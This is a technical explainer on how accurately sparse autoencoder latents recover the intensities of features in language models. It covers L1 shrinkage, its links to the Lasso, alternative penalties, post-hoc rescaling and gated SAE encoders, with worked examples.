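# How faithfully sparse autoencoders recover feature magnitudes

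## What the magnitude of a latent is meant to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a non-negative number. The SAE selects these directions from the thousands or millions it has learned. Researchers interpret the number as a strength. If a direction corresponds to French text, a larger number should mean that the language model represents the text as French more strongly. Researchers use these numbers to rank directions, trigger alarms above a threshold, and compare inputs. All of these uses are unreliable if the numbers are inaccurate, which can happen in several ways.

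### Features as directions

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. A single entry, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

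Most SAE work starts from a different assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote down in roughly this form:

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{w}_1 + a_2\mathbf{w}_2 + a_3\mathbf{w}_3 + \dots$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector. Each $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of one feature, a property that the network represents. The coefficient $a_i$ is the feature's intensity, meaning how strongly it is present on this input, and is zero if the feature is absent. Chris Olah split the idea into two requirements in the July 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Features must combine by addition, and a feature must become more intense by scaling, which moves the vector further along the same ray. A magnitude can measure intensity only if the scaling requirement holds.

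The assumption doesn't hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are, and they collect counterexamples to the strong version. For example, GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

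Even a genuine direction can encode something other than a strength. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions that encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a strength gives more of the same thing, but doubling a cosine gives a different cosine or an impossible value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against reading every magnitude as the amount of a property in the input. That reading is plausible for loudness or redness, but a particular bridge is either mentioned or not. The magnitude for the bridge is closer to how much evidence the input gives for it, or how salient it is for predicting the next token. So intensity means the strength of the network's own representation, which may or may not track a quantity in the world.

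A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that the networks could store more than $n$ features if the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent on most inputs. They called this superposition. It works because a high-dimensional space has far more than $n$ directions that are almost perpendicular.

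A reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. This interference may make the reading too high or too low, or positive when the feature is absent. Sparse features rarely interfere because they are rarely active together, and a network can filter out small amounts of interference with a nonlinear step. But storing a feature as a direction does not guarantee that it can be read back, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the two as separate assumptions, called linear representation and linear accessibility.

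### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Bricken and colleagues used the standard design on their one-layer model, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as follows:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

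$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The first line is the encoder. Each learned unit of the SAE, or latent, has its own row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder projects the input onto that row and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, giving the latent's output, $f_i$. (Many papers call latents features, though a latent is only an estimate of a feature.) The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by its latent's output and adds up the results to produce $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a reconstruction of the original vector. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons.

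Training minimises a sum of two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the outputs and is meant to keep most latents at zero. The support is the set of latents that are above zero on an input, and L0 is the size of the support, which papers usually report as an average over many inputs. Researchers want L0 itself to be small, but L0 is a count and has no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. The L1 penalty also pulls the magnitudes of active latents towards zero.

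The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Conerly and colleagues report results for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a one-layer model in the April 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average L0 from about 100 to about 20 and increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13.

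A case small enough to do by hand helps here. Take two dimensions and three feature directions of length one, spread evenly at 120° to each other:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=(-0.5,\ 0.866),\qquad \mathbf{d}_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

Let the SAE have three latents with these directions as both their encoder and decoder directions, and set all biases to zero. Suppose only the first feature is active, with intensity 2, so that $\mathbf{x}=(2,0)$. The pre-activations are the dot products of $\mathbf{x}$ with the three directions, which are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving magnitudes of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is $2\,\mathbf{d}_1=(2,0)$, which is exact. L0 is 1 and the sum of the magnitudes is 2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show that recovery is perfect at every intensity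 as long as only one feature is active at a time.

If the second feature is also active, with intensity 1, the activation vector becomes $(1.5,\ 0.866)$ and the pre-activations become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The first latent is then 1.5, although its feature's true intensity is 2, and the second latent is 0, although its feature is active. In a worse case noted by Shi and colleagues, all three features have equal intensity, so their directions cancel, the activation vector is zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one. Three directions are crowded in a plane, so this example doesn't show how large interference gets in a real model.

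### What fixes the scale

The magnitudes in the example were meaningful only because the decoder directions had length one. Suppose we halve the first latent's encoder row and double its decoder direction. On the input $(2,0)$, the latent now outputs 1 instead of 2, and the decoder multiplies that by $(2,0)$. The reconstruction and the support are unchanged, but the number meant to measure intensity has halved, and we could repeat the rescaling to make it as small as we like.

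Training would in fact exploit this freedom. The L1 penalty in the example falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$ when the output halves, and the reconstruction error stays put, so the optimiser could shrink the penalty towards nothing without making the SAE any sparser. There are two standard remedies. Bricken and colleagues constrain every decoder direction to have length one, which removes the freedom outright. The April *Circuits Updates* instead leaves the lengths free and weights each output by the length of its decoder direction:

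$$\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Halving $f_i$ while doubling $\mathbf{d}_i$ now leaves the penalty unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) calls it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

Under the weighted penalty, a latent's magnitude is $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the length of its contribution to the reconstruction, rather than the raw output $f_i$. Anthropic converts the trained SAE so that each latent's raw output equals this magnitude, by multiplying its encoder row and encoder bias by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ and dividing its decoder direction by the same number. The reconstructions stay the same because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive constant multiplies the ReLU's output by that constant. Anyone comparing magnitudes between two SAEs has to check whether each was converted and how its inputs were scaled. Anthropic first rescales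 the whole dataset so that the average activation vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, which changes the units in which magnitudes are measured.

Giving decoder directions unit length makes latent magnitudes comparable, but not necessarily correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for simple data in which every activation vector lies along a single line $\mathbf{v}$, so that $\mathbf{x}=a\mathbf{v}$. The obvious SAE has one latent with direction $\mathbf{v}$ and magnitude $a$ when $a$ is positive. The proof uses two latents whose unit directions are tilted away from $\mathbf{v}$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides. If each has magnitude $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the tilts cancel in the decoder's sum and the reconstruction is perfect. Each magnitude is about half of $a$ when the tilt is slight, equals $a$ at 60°, and exceeds $a$ at steeper angles.

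Infinitely many SAEs with unit decoder directions therefore reconstruct this data without error, and their magnitudes can differ by any factor. Sparsity distinguishes them, because the tilted pair uses two latents where one would be enough, and its magnitudes sum to $a/\cos\theta$, which is always more than $a$. So a good reconstruction score is weak evidence about magnitudes, and it gets weaker the more latents an SAE can use for each input.

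### Four things that fidelity can mean

Even if the decoder directions have length one and a latent points in the right direction, saying that its magnitude is faithful could mean at least four different things.

A latent has the correct scale when its magnitude equals the feature's intensity. If the feature is present at 2, the latent outputs 2. Correct scale matters when adding contributions together or comparing one latent with another. Measures of scale are often pooled across latents. For example, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a "feature shrinkage ratio", the total absolute size of the reconstruction divided by that of the original, which is 1 when overall size is preserved. A pooled ratio can reveal a general bias, but it can't show that any particular latent has the correct scale, because it can equal 1 when some latents are too high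 and others too low.

Correct ordering is a weaker requirement than correct scale, because a latent's magnitude only has to be larger on inputs where the feature is more intense. A latent that always outputs exactly half the intensity has the wrong scale but the correct ordering, which is enough for finding the inputs on which the feature is strongest. Ordering still depends on the assumption that strength keeps rising as the vector moves along the direction, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that magnitudes may saturate in practice.

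A latent has correct support if it is non-zero on exactly those inputs where the feature is present, regardless of its magnitude. Researchers often measure scale and ordering only on inputs where the latent is active, so these scores ignore every input where the latent is wrongly zero.

A latent can easily get one of the three right and the others wrong. If the first latent of the worked example has an encoder bias of −0.5 and its feature appears alone at intensities of 2, 1 and 0.4, the latent outputs 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The order is right, but the scale is wrong, and no single multiplication can correct it because a ratio of two to one has become three to one. The support is also wrong because the latent outputs 0 for the faintest instance.

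The remaining claim is that the magnitude should agree with how the model uses the feature in later layers. Standard SAE training doesn't involve those layers, so it doesn't guarantee this agreement, and testing for it requires an intervention. In the same April update from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey zeroed or doubled latents on inputs where they were active and measured how much the language model's loss rose. He compared this with the effect of other perturbations, and the preliminary results suggested that the latents' directions influence the model more than chance would predict. But a rise in loss doesn't show whether a doubled magnitude counts as twice the intensity for the later layers. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features, which places a claim near the bottom if it shows only that a feature's value can be read from the activations, and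 near the top if an intervention shows that the network relies on the feature.

A latent can do well on use and fail completely on support. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network with 8 dimensions on 32 synthetic features, then trained SAEs on the network's activations. The network stored some features in pairs pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. For one such pair, features 1 and 8, an SAE learned a single latent covering the shared axis. The latent was active on every test input that contained feature 1 but on none of the 500 inputs that contained only feature 8, because feature 8 makes the pre-activation negative and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Yet the latent's direction matched feature 8 with a cosine similarity of 0.9997, ignoring sign, which counts as an excellent recovery by the usual geometric test.

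Someone monitoring feature 8 through this latent would always read zero. But manually setting such a latent to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, raises the network's output for the hidden feature. Across five opposite pairs, Bal found that the intended output moved between 143 and 310 times as much as the others did on average. This is a toy network, and the opposite pairs arise because it packs features tightly. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2-small, and only seven had a closely matching latent. One of those seven latents never fired when its concept was present, but seven is far too small a sample to estimate a rate.

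## The L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes, to early 2024

The L1 penalty makes an SAE's feature activations sparse, but it also makes their magnitudes too small. Statisticians knew about this side effect more than twenty years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, because they had used the same penalty to choose variables for regressions.

### From the Lasso to the sparse autoencoder

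A regression predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. Ordinary least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the squared error, and it normally gives every predictor a non-zero coefficient. Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) proposed minimising the same error while capping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This is equivalent to adding a term proportional to that sum, the L1 penalty, to the error. It makes some coefficients exactly zero, so the Lasso selects predictors as well as weighting them.

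The Lasso's non-zero coefficients are smaller than the least-squares ones. If the predictors are perpendicular, the Lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount, and any coefficient that would cross zero stops there. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, instead multiplies them all by one factor and sets none to zero. Hard thresholding deletes the small coefficients and leaves the rest alone. Lecture slides from ETH Zurich derive hard thresholding from an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed penalty for each non-zero coefficient, and note that the Lasso, unlike least squares, is biased.

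The bias appears in Tibshirani's own example, in which he fitted eight predictors to measurements from men with prostate cancer. The Lasso kept the same three predictors as subset selection, which picks the best small group of predictors and fits them without a penalty. Compared with the regression on all eight predictors, the Lasso gave those three smaller coefficients, while subset selection tended to give them larger ones.

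Tibshirani thought this shrinkage was worth accepting because least-squares coefficients can vary a lot from one sample to the next, and a little bias can reduce that variation enough to improve predictions. This argument only works if prediction is the goal. The magnitude of a latent is supposed to be a measurement, and shrinkage makes it inaccurate by always biasing it low.

The L1 penalty in SAEs comes from sparse coding, an older method that represents each input as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the sparse coding loss as a squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is also the loss used to train SAEs. Once the directions are fixed, finding the magnitudes for one input is a Lasso problem, with the directions as predictors and the magnitudes as coefficients.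 Sparse coding solves this problem separately for every input, while an SAE's encoder computes the magnitudes in a single step.

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, found few papers on sparse autoencoders that used the L1 penalty, and described alternatives such as $\log(1+a^2)$. By 2023 L1 was standard. Two teams published L1-trained SAEs for language models that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere. According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, both followed an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues.

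### What the penalty does to one latent

Suppose that only one feature is active, with intensity $g$, and that one latent has exactly the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If the latent outputs $a$, the squared error is $(a-g)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda a$. The best output minimises

$$(a-g)^2+\lambda a,\qquad a\ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative $2(a-g)+\lambda$ to zero gives $a=g-\lambda/2$. If $g$ is below $\lambda/2$ this would be negative, which the latent can't output, so the best value is zero:

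$$a=\max\left(0,\ g-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

This shrinkage is the Lasso's soft threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the case $\lambda=1$ and $g=1$, where the latent outputs ½ even though a perfect reconstruction is available. Lowering the output from its perfect value reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit, while the squared error barely rises at first because the square of a small shortfall is tiny. The total loss therefore keeps falling until the shortfall reaches $\lambda/2$.

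An ordinary SAE encoder can implement this rule exactly. Goroshin and LeCun noted in *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) that a ReLU with an encoder bias behaves like a soft threshold for positive values. The latent from the earlier example, with a bias of −0.5, turned intensities of 2, 1 and 0.4 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Those outputs are optimal when $\lambda=1$, although they looked like a defect of that latent.

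The same happens to any feature that appears alone. The L1 penalty preserves the differences between instances with magnitudes above $\lambda/2$ and loses all instances below it.

Things are less tidy when several features are active. If the encoder could choose the best magnitudes for an input, the part of the input left unexplained would satisfy

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})=\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

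for every active latent $i$. With two active latents whose directions have a cosine of $c$, each magnitude then falls short by $(\lambda/2)/(1+c)$. This agrees with Tibshirani's result that two positive Lasso coefficients fall by equal amounts even when their predictors are correlated. In the earlier example the directions were 120° apart, so $c=-0.5$ and each latent loses $\lambda$, twice as much as it would lose alone. With $\lambda=0.2$, intensities of 2 and 1 become 1.8 and 0.8. A latent can therefore lose different amounts on different inputs, depending on which others are active. If two inputs contain a feature at nearly the same intensity, the penalty could put them in the wrong order.

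### Penalties that shrink strong features less

The derivation carries over to other penalties. If $\lambda S(a)$ replaces $\lambda a$, an active latent's best magnitude satisfies

$$a+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}S'(a)=g.$$

The shortfall is $\lambda/2$ times the slope of the penalty at the latent's final magnitude. The L1 penalty has a slope of one everywhere, so it shrinks strong and weak features by the same amount. A saturating penalty flattens as magnitudes grow, so it shrinks strong features less than weak ones.

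The table works this out for five penalties, with $\lambda=1$ and one feature active at a time.

| Penalty $S(a)$ | Slope $S'(a)$ | Magnitude at intensity 5 | At intensity 1 | At intensity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (L1) | $1$ | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $a^2$ (ridge) | $2a$ | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $\log(1+a^2)$ | $2a/(1+a^2)$ | 4.80 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| $\sqrt{a}$ | $1/(2\sqrt{a})$ | 4.89 | 0.70 | 0 |
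| $\tanh(a)$ | $1-\tanh^2(a)$ | 5.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

The logarithmic penalty shrinks strong features only a little, but it doesn't produce exact zeros because its slope vanishes at zero. To give a sparse code with accurate strong magnitudes, a penalty has to be steep at zero and flat further out. The square root is the most extreme case, with an infinite slope at zero. Switching a latent on by a tiny amount then always adds more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error, so zero is a local optimum at every intensity, even when a large output would give a lower total loss. In the table's setting, the large output is better only above an intensity of about 0.94, where the best magnitude jumps from zero to two thirds of the intensity.

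Anthropic tried a tanh penalty in its February 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Adam Jermyn and three colleagues suspected that shrinkage was one reason their SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than they had hoped. They used $(A/B)\tanh(aB)$, where $A$ sets the slope at zero and $B$ sets how quickly the penalty flattens. This penalty pushes a barely active latent towards zero just as an L1 penalty does, but it hardly affects a strongly active one.

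The resulting SAEs preserved more performance at any given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Jermyn and his colleagues traced this to latents that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. They couldn't eliminate these latents by varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range, or by making the tanh penalty heavier. The second failure is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that L1 keeps such latents in check by penalising strong activity. The team put the method aside. Later in 2024, Anthropic found that other ways of reducing shrinkage also produced frequently active latents, but that in very sparse SAEs these seemed no harder to interpret. Its researchers concluded that the tanh latents might have been less pathological than they had thought.

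Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tested the square root in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt-ing L1*, following an idea of Lucia Quirke's. They trained SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The lengths of the reconstructions came much closer to the lengths of the inputs. The squared error also fell at a given L0, except in the sparsest SAEs, at an L0 of around 15, where the advantage disappeared. Taking the square root twice worked less well than taking it once. They also found more latents that were almost never active, the opposite of the problem with the tanh penalty. So two penalties that both penalize strong features less than L1 does can have quite different effects on which latents an SAE learns.

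The trap at zero is a reason not to train with such a penalty from the start. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, penalised $\sum_i a_i^p$ and changed $p$ during training, a method they call p-annealing. Training begins with $p=1$, the ordinary L1 penalty, so that the SAE can reach a reasonable solution. Later, $p$ falls steadily to 0.2, where the penalty is much closer to a count of active latents. At $p=0.2$, the penalty's slope at a magnitude of 5 is about a quarter of its slope at 1.

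Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so the coefficient $\lambda$ must change too. At each step, Karvonen and colleagues calculate the penalty on recent batches under the old $p$ and the new one, then multiply $\lambda$ by the ratio of the old value to the new, which keeps the total strength of the penalty about the same. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$.

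Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, and report that it caused considerably less shrinkage than L1. It also improved a score they call coverage, which measures how well the best latent for each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, detects that property. Coverage is little evidence about magnitudes, however, because it turns each latent into a yes-or-no detector by comparing its output with a fraction of its own maximum. Halving all of a latent's outputs would leave the score unchanged.

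### Shrinkage in Pythia-70m

In February 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey measured this effect, which they called feature suppression, in a language model. Cunningham and colleagues had already found that inserting an SAE's reconstructions into the second layer of Pythia-70m raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40. Wright and Sharkey wanted to know how much of this kind of damage the L1 penalty caused.

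They trained one SAE for each of the model's six layers, using the residual stream, which is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, and each SAE had 2,048 latents, with an average of 13 to 81 active per token. The L1 coefficient, $c$, was 0.002.

That coefficient looks tiny, but Wright and Sharkey divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, $d$. For one latent their loss is

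$$\frac{(a-g)^2}{d}+ca,$$

and the best output is $g-cd/2$. With $c=0.002$ and $d=512$, the amount subtracted is 0.512. A feature with an intensity of 5 would come out at 4.488, a loss of about 10%. One with an intensity of 1 would come out at 0.488 and lose more than half, and one with an intensity of 0.4 would disappear. Anyone comparing L1 coefficients between papers has to check for this division, since the same 0.002 without it would subtract only 0.001.

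In the first five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 0.84 to 0.89 times as long as the inputs. In the last layer, the ratio was 0.995. This exception is consistent with the derivation, because a fixed loss of 0.512 is proportionally small if intensities in that layer are large.

A low ratio doesn't prove that magnitudes are too small, since a reconstruction that leaves out some features will also be short. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later used a measure that avoids this ambiguity, the reconstruction bias γ, which falls below 1 only if scaling up all the reconstructions by the same factor would reduce their error. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and later Bal tested the magnitudes more directly. They kept an L1-trained SAE's decoder and set of active features fixed and re-solved for the best magnitudes. The magnitudes rose,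 in Bal's case by nearly a quarter on average.

### Repairing a trained SAE

To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey took trained SAEs, gave each latent an adjustable scale between the encoder and the decoder, and trained some of the parameters further with no sparsity penalty. Statisticians had proposed a similar method for the Lasso, using it to select predictors and then refitting their coefficients without the penalty.

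The repair worked only if the encoder stayed frozen. Every version that retrained any part of the encoder, even just its biases, drastically increased the number of active latents. Without a penalty, the loss doesn't reward zeros, and using another latent nearly always lets the decoder match the input a little better. A negative encoder bias lowers a latent's magnitude when its feature is present, but it also keeps the latent at zero when interference produces a weak positive signal. Raising the bias restores the magnitude but also lets interference activate the latent. With a frozen encoder, a latent at zero stays at zero however it is rescaled, so the set of active latents can't change.

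The table gives average results over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the extra perplexity from inserting the reconstructions into the language model.

| What Wright and Sharkey trained further | Reduction in squared error | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the original loss | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and the decoder's bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
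| Scales and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

More training with the original loss brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from removing the penalty. Adjusting the scales alone produced about two thirds of the improvement, without changing any latent's direction or when it was active. Training the whole decoder also let the directions rotate, usually only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.983 between old and new. More than 90% of the squared error and three quarters of the perplexity gap remained. The penalty may have caused some of what remained, because an SAE trained with L1 can learn poor directions that no rescaling will correct, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out.

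Scales also fall short because no single multiplier can undo a subtraction at every intensity. Suppose a latent's feature appears equally often at 5 and at 1, and shrinkage lowers each output by 0.512, to 4.488 and 0.488. The scale that minimises the squared error is about 1.125, which changes the outputs to 5.05 and 0.55. The strong instance is now slightly too high, and the weak one is little more than half its true value. In this simple case, adding 0.512 to every non-zero output would correct both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later allowed a shift as well as a rescaling in a comparison with their own encoder. Neither scaling nor shifting can recover an instance that the encoder has set to zero.

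Anthropic's researchers had just given up on tanh when they called the repair a promising direction. It improves the reconstruction, and it raised the average length ratios in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98. But strong instances dominate both the length of the vector and the error that sets the scale, so the magnitudes of weak instances can still be far too low.

### Where the measurements depart from the theory

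The derivation also predicts that weakly active latents should need larger scales to correct the shrinkage, because a fixed loss of $cd/2$ is a bigger fraction of a weak feature than of a strong one. How often a feature appears should make no difference, because if it is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $p$ multiplies both its squared error and its penalty and cancels out when we solve for the best magnitude.

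Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions on the fifth layer, excluding latents that were practically never active, and report similar results in the other layers. The prediction about strength held up, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's correction factor and the logarithm of its average magnitude. When they measured the correction as an amount added to each magnitude instead of a factor multiplying it, its correlation with strength was only −0.08, as expected if every latent loses the same amount.

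A latent's frequency had a correlation of 0.79 with its correction factor, although frequency was supposed to be irrelevant. The correlation was still 0.65 after accounting for strength, so the tendency of frequent latents to be weak does not fully explain it. The corresponding correlation between frequency and the amount added was 0.57. Holding frequency constant also raised the correlation between strength and the amount added to 0.38, which makes the apparent confirmation less clear.

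The derivation assumes that each latent's feature appears alone or with very little interference from others. Dozens of latents are active together in these SAEs, so that assumption may be where the theory fails, although the correlations can't confirm this. In practice, the latents that needed the most correction were active often but weakly.

Wright and Sharkey described a second source of low magnitudes, regression dilution, which is unrelated to the penalty. In an ordinary regression, noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted slope. An SAE's encoder has this kind of noise because its estimate of a feature includes interference from other features. Using the estimates at full strength would add that interference to the reconstruction. Scaling them down reduces the overall error, but it also lowers the magnitude when the feature is present.

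To see the size of the effect, ignore the ReLU and the biases, and suppose the reading is $g+n$, where the interference $n$ averages zero and is unrelated to $g$. The factor that gives the smallest squared error is

$$s=\frac{E[g^2]}{E[g^2]+E[n^2]},$$

where $E$ means the average over all inputs. Let the feature have an intensity of 2 whenever it is present, and let the interference have a typical size of 0.2, so that $E[n^2]=0.04$. If the feature is present on 10% of inputs, $s$ is 0.91 and the average magnitude when it is present is 1.82. If it is present on 1% of inputs, $s$ is 0.5 and the magnitude is 1. Rare features suffer more because a larger share of what the encoder picks up along their directions is interference.

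This formula doesn't contain $\lambda$, so replacing L1 with tanh or a smaller power doesn't remove the effect. We shouldn't expect Wright and Sharkey's repair to remove it either, because the repair minimises squared error, and when the reading is noisy, the low magnitude minimises squared error. Dilution also doesn't explain their puzzling correlation, because it lowers the magnitudes of rare features most, while the largest corrections went to frequent latents. An encoder that set weak readings to zero and passed strong ones through at full size would help, since the interference in this example is ten times smaller than the feature.

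## Gated encoders and the separation of detection from magnitude, April 2024

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the gated SAE, whose encoder sets weak readings to zero and passes strong ones through at full size.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" starts from the two uses of an ordinary ReLU encoder's output. An output above zero means that the latent's feature is present, and the size of the output estimates how strongly. Only detection needs the L1 penalty, because without the penalty the encoder would activate far too many latents. The penalty doesn't improve the estimate of strength and makes it too low. But an ordinary encoder uses the same number for both purposes, so the penalty affects both. This is why Wright and Sharkey had to freeze the encoder when they removed the penalty.

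### Two paths through the encoder

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. The gate path gives a pre-activation,

$$\pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate},i}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate},i},$$

and only its sign matters for the output. If it is positive, the latent is active. The magnitude path then supplies the size:

$$\tilde f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{1}[\pi_i(\mathbf{x})>0]\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_{\text{mag},i}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag},i}\big)$$

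The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Two full encoders would need twice as many encoder weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by tying the paths together, so that both use the same direction and differ only in scale and bias:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{mag},i}=e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate},i}$$

Each latent then has only two more parameters than an ordinary one, the scale $r_i$ and the extra bias. With this tying, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU, an activation function that jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold.

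Having separate biases for the gate and the magnitude lets a latent filter out weak activations without shrinking strong ones. The latent from the earlier sections, with an encoder bias of −0.5, turned intensities of 2, 1 and 0.4 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If we move the −0.5 to the gate and set $r_i$ and the magnitude bias to zero, the gate's pre-activations are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.1, so the gate opens only for the two stronger instances. The magnitude path passes these through at full size, and the latent outputs 2, 1 and 0. This corrects the scale wherever the latent is active, but the latent still misses the weakest instance.

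### Why the loss has three terms

The obvious way to train this encoder is to keep the old loss and apply the L1 penalty to the gate alone. That fails because the gate's output is a step. A tiny change in the pre-activation almost never changes whether the gate is open, so the gradient through the step is zero and training can't adjust the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this loss instead:

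$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}})\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)+\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2$$

The first term in the loss is the usual reconstruction error, computed from the SAE's actual output. It trains the decoder and the magnitude path, and no penalty counteracts it.

The sparsity term applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, which has a useful gradient. By itself, this term would close every gate, since lowering a positive pre-activation always lowers the penalty. A gate could also stay open with almost no penalty if its pre-activation shrank to a tiny positive number, because the gate's output depends only on the sign.

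The auxiliary term at the end prevents both. It treats the gate's positive pre-activations as if they were magnitudes, passes them through the decoder, and adds the resulting error to the loss. Closing a useful gate or shrinking its pre-activation increases that error. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) removed this term from a later variant of the design. The variant then used only about two latents per token at every value of $\lambda$ tested, and 98% of its latents were dead, meaning practically never active.

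The sparsity and auxiliary terms together are the old L1 loss applied to the gate, so the gate's pre-activations shrink as the outputs of an ordinary SAE do. This doesn't harm the magnitudes as long as nothing else depends on the shrunken values. If the auxiliary term could change the decoder, it would partly fit the decoder's directions to those values, so it uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which training treats as a constant. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it on the one-layer language model GELU-1L, the SAEs reconstructed less well at a given L0. The penalty can still influence the encoder's directions through the gate, because the gate and magnitude paths share them. This seems to do little damage, since giving each path its own directions made the results slightly worse.

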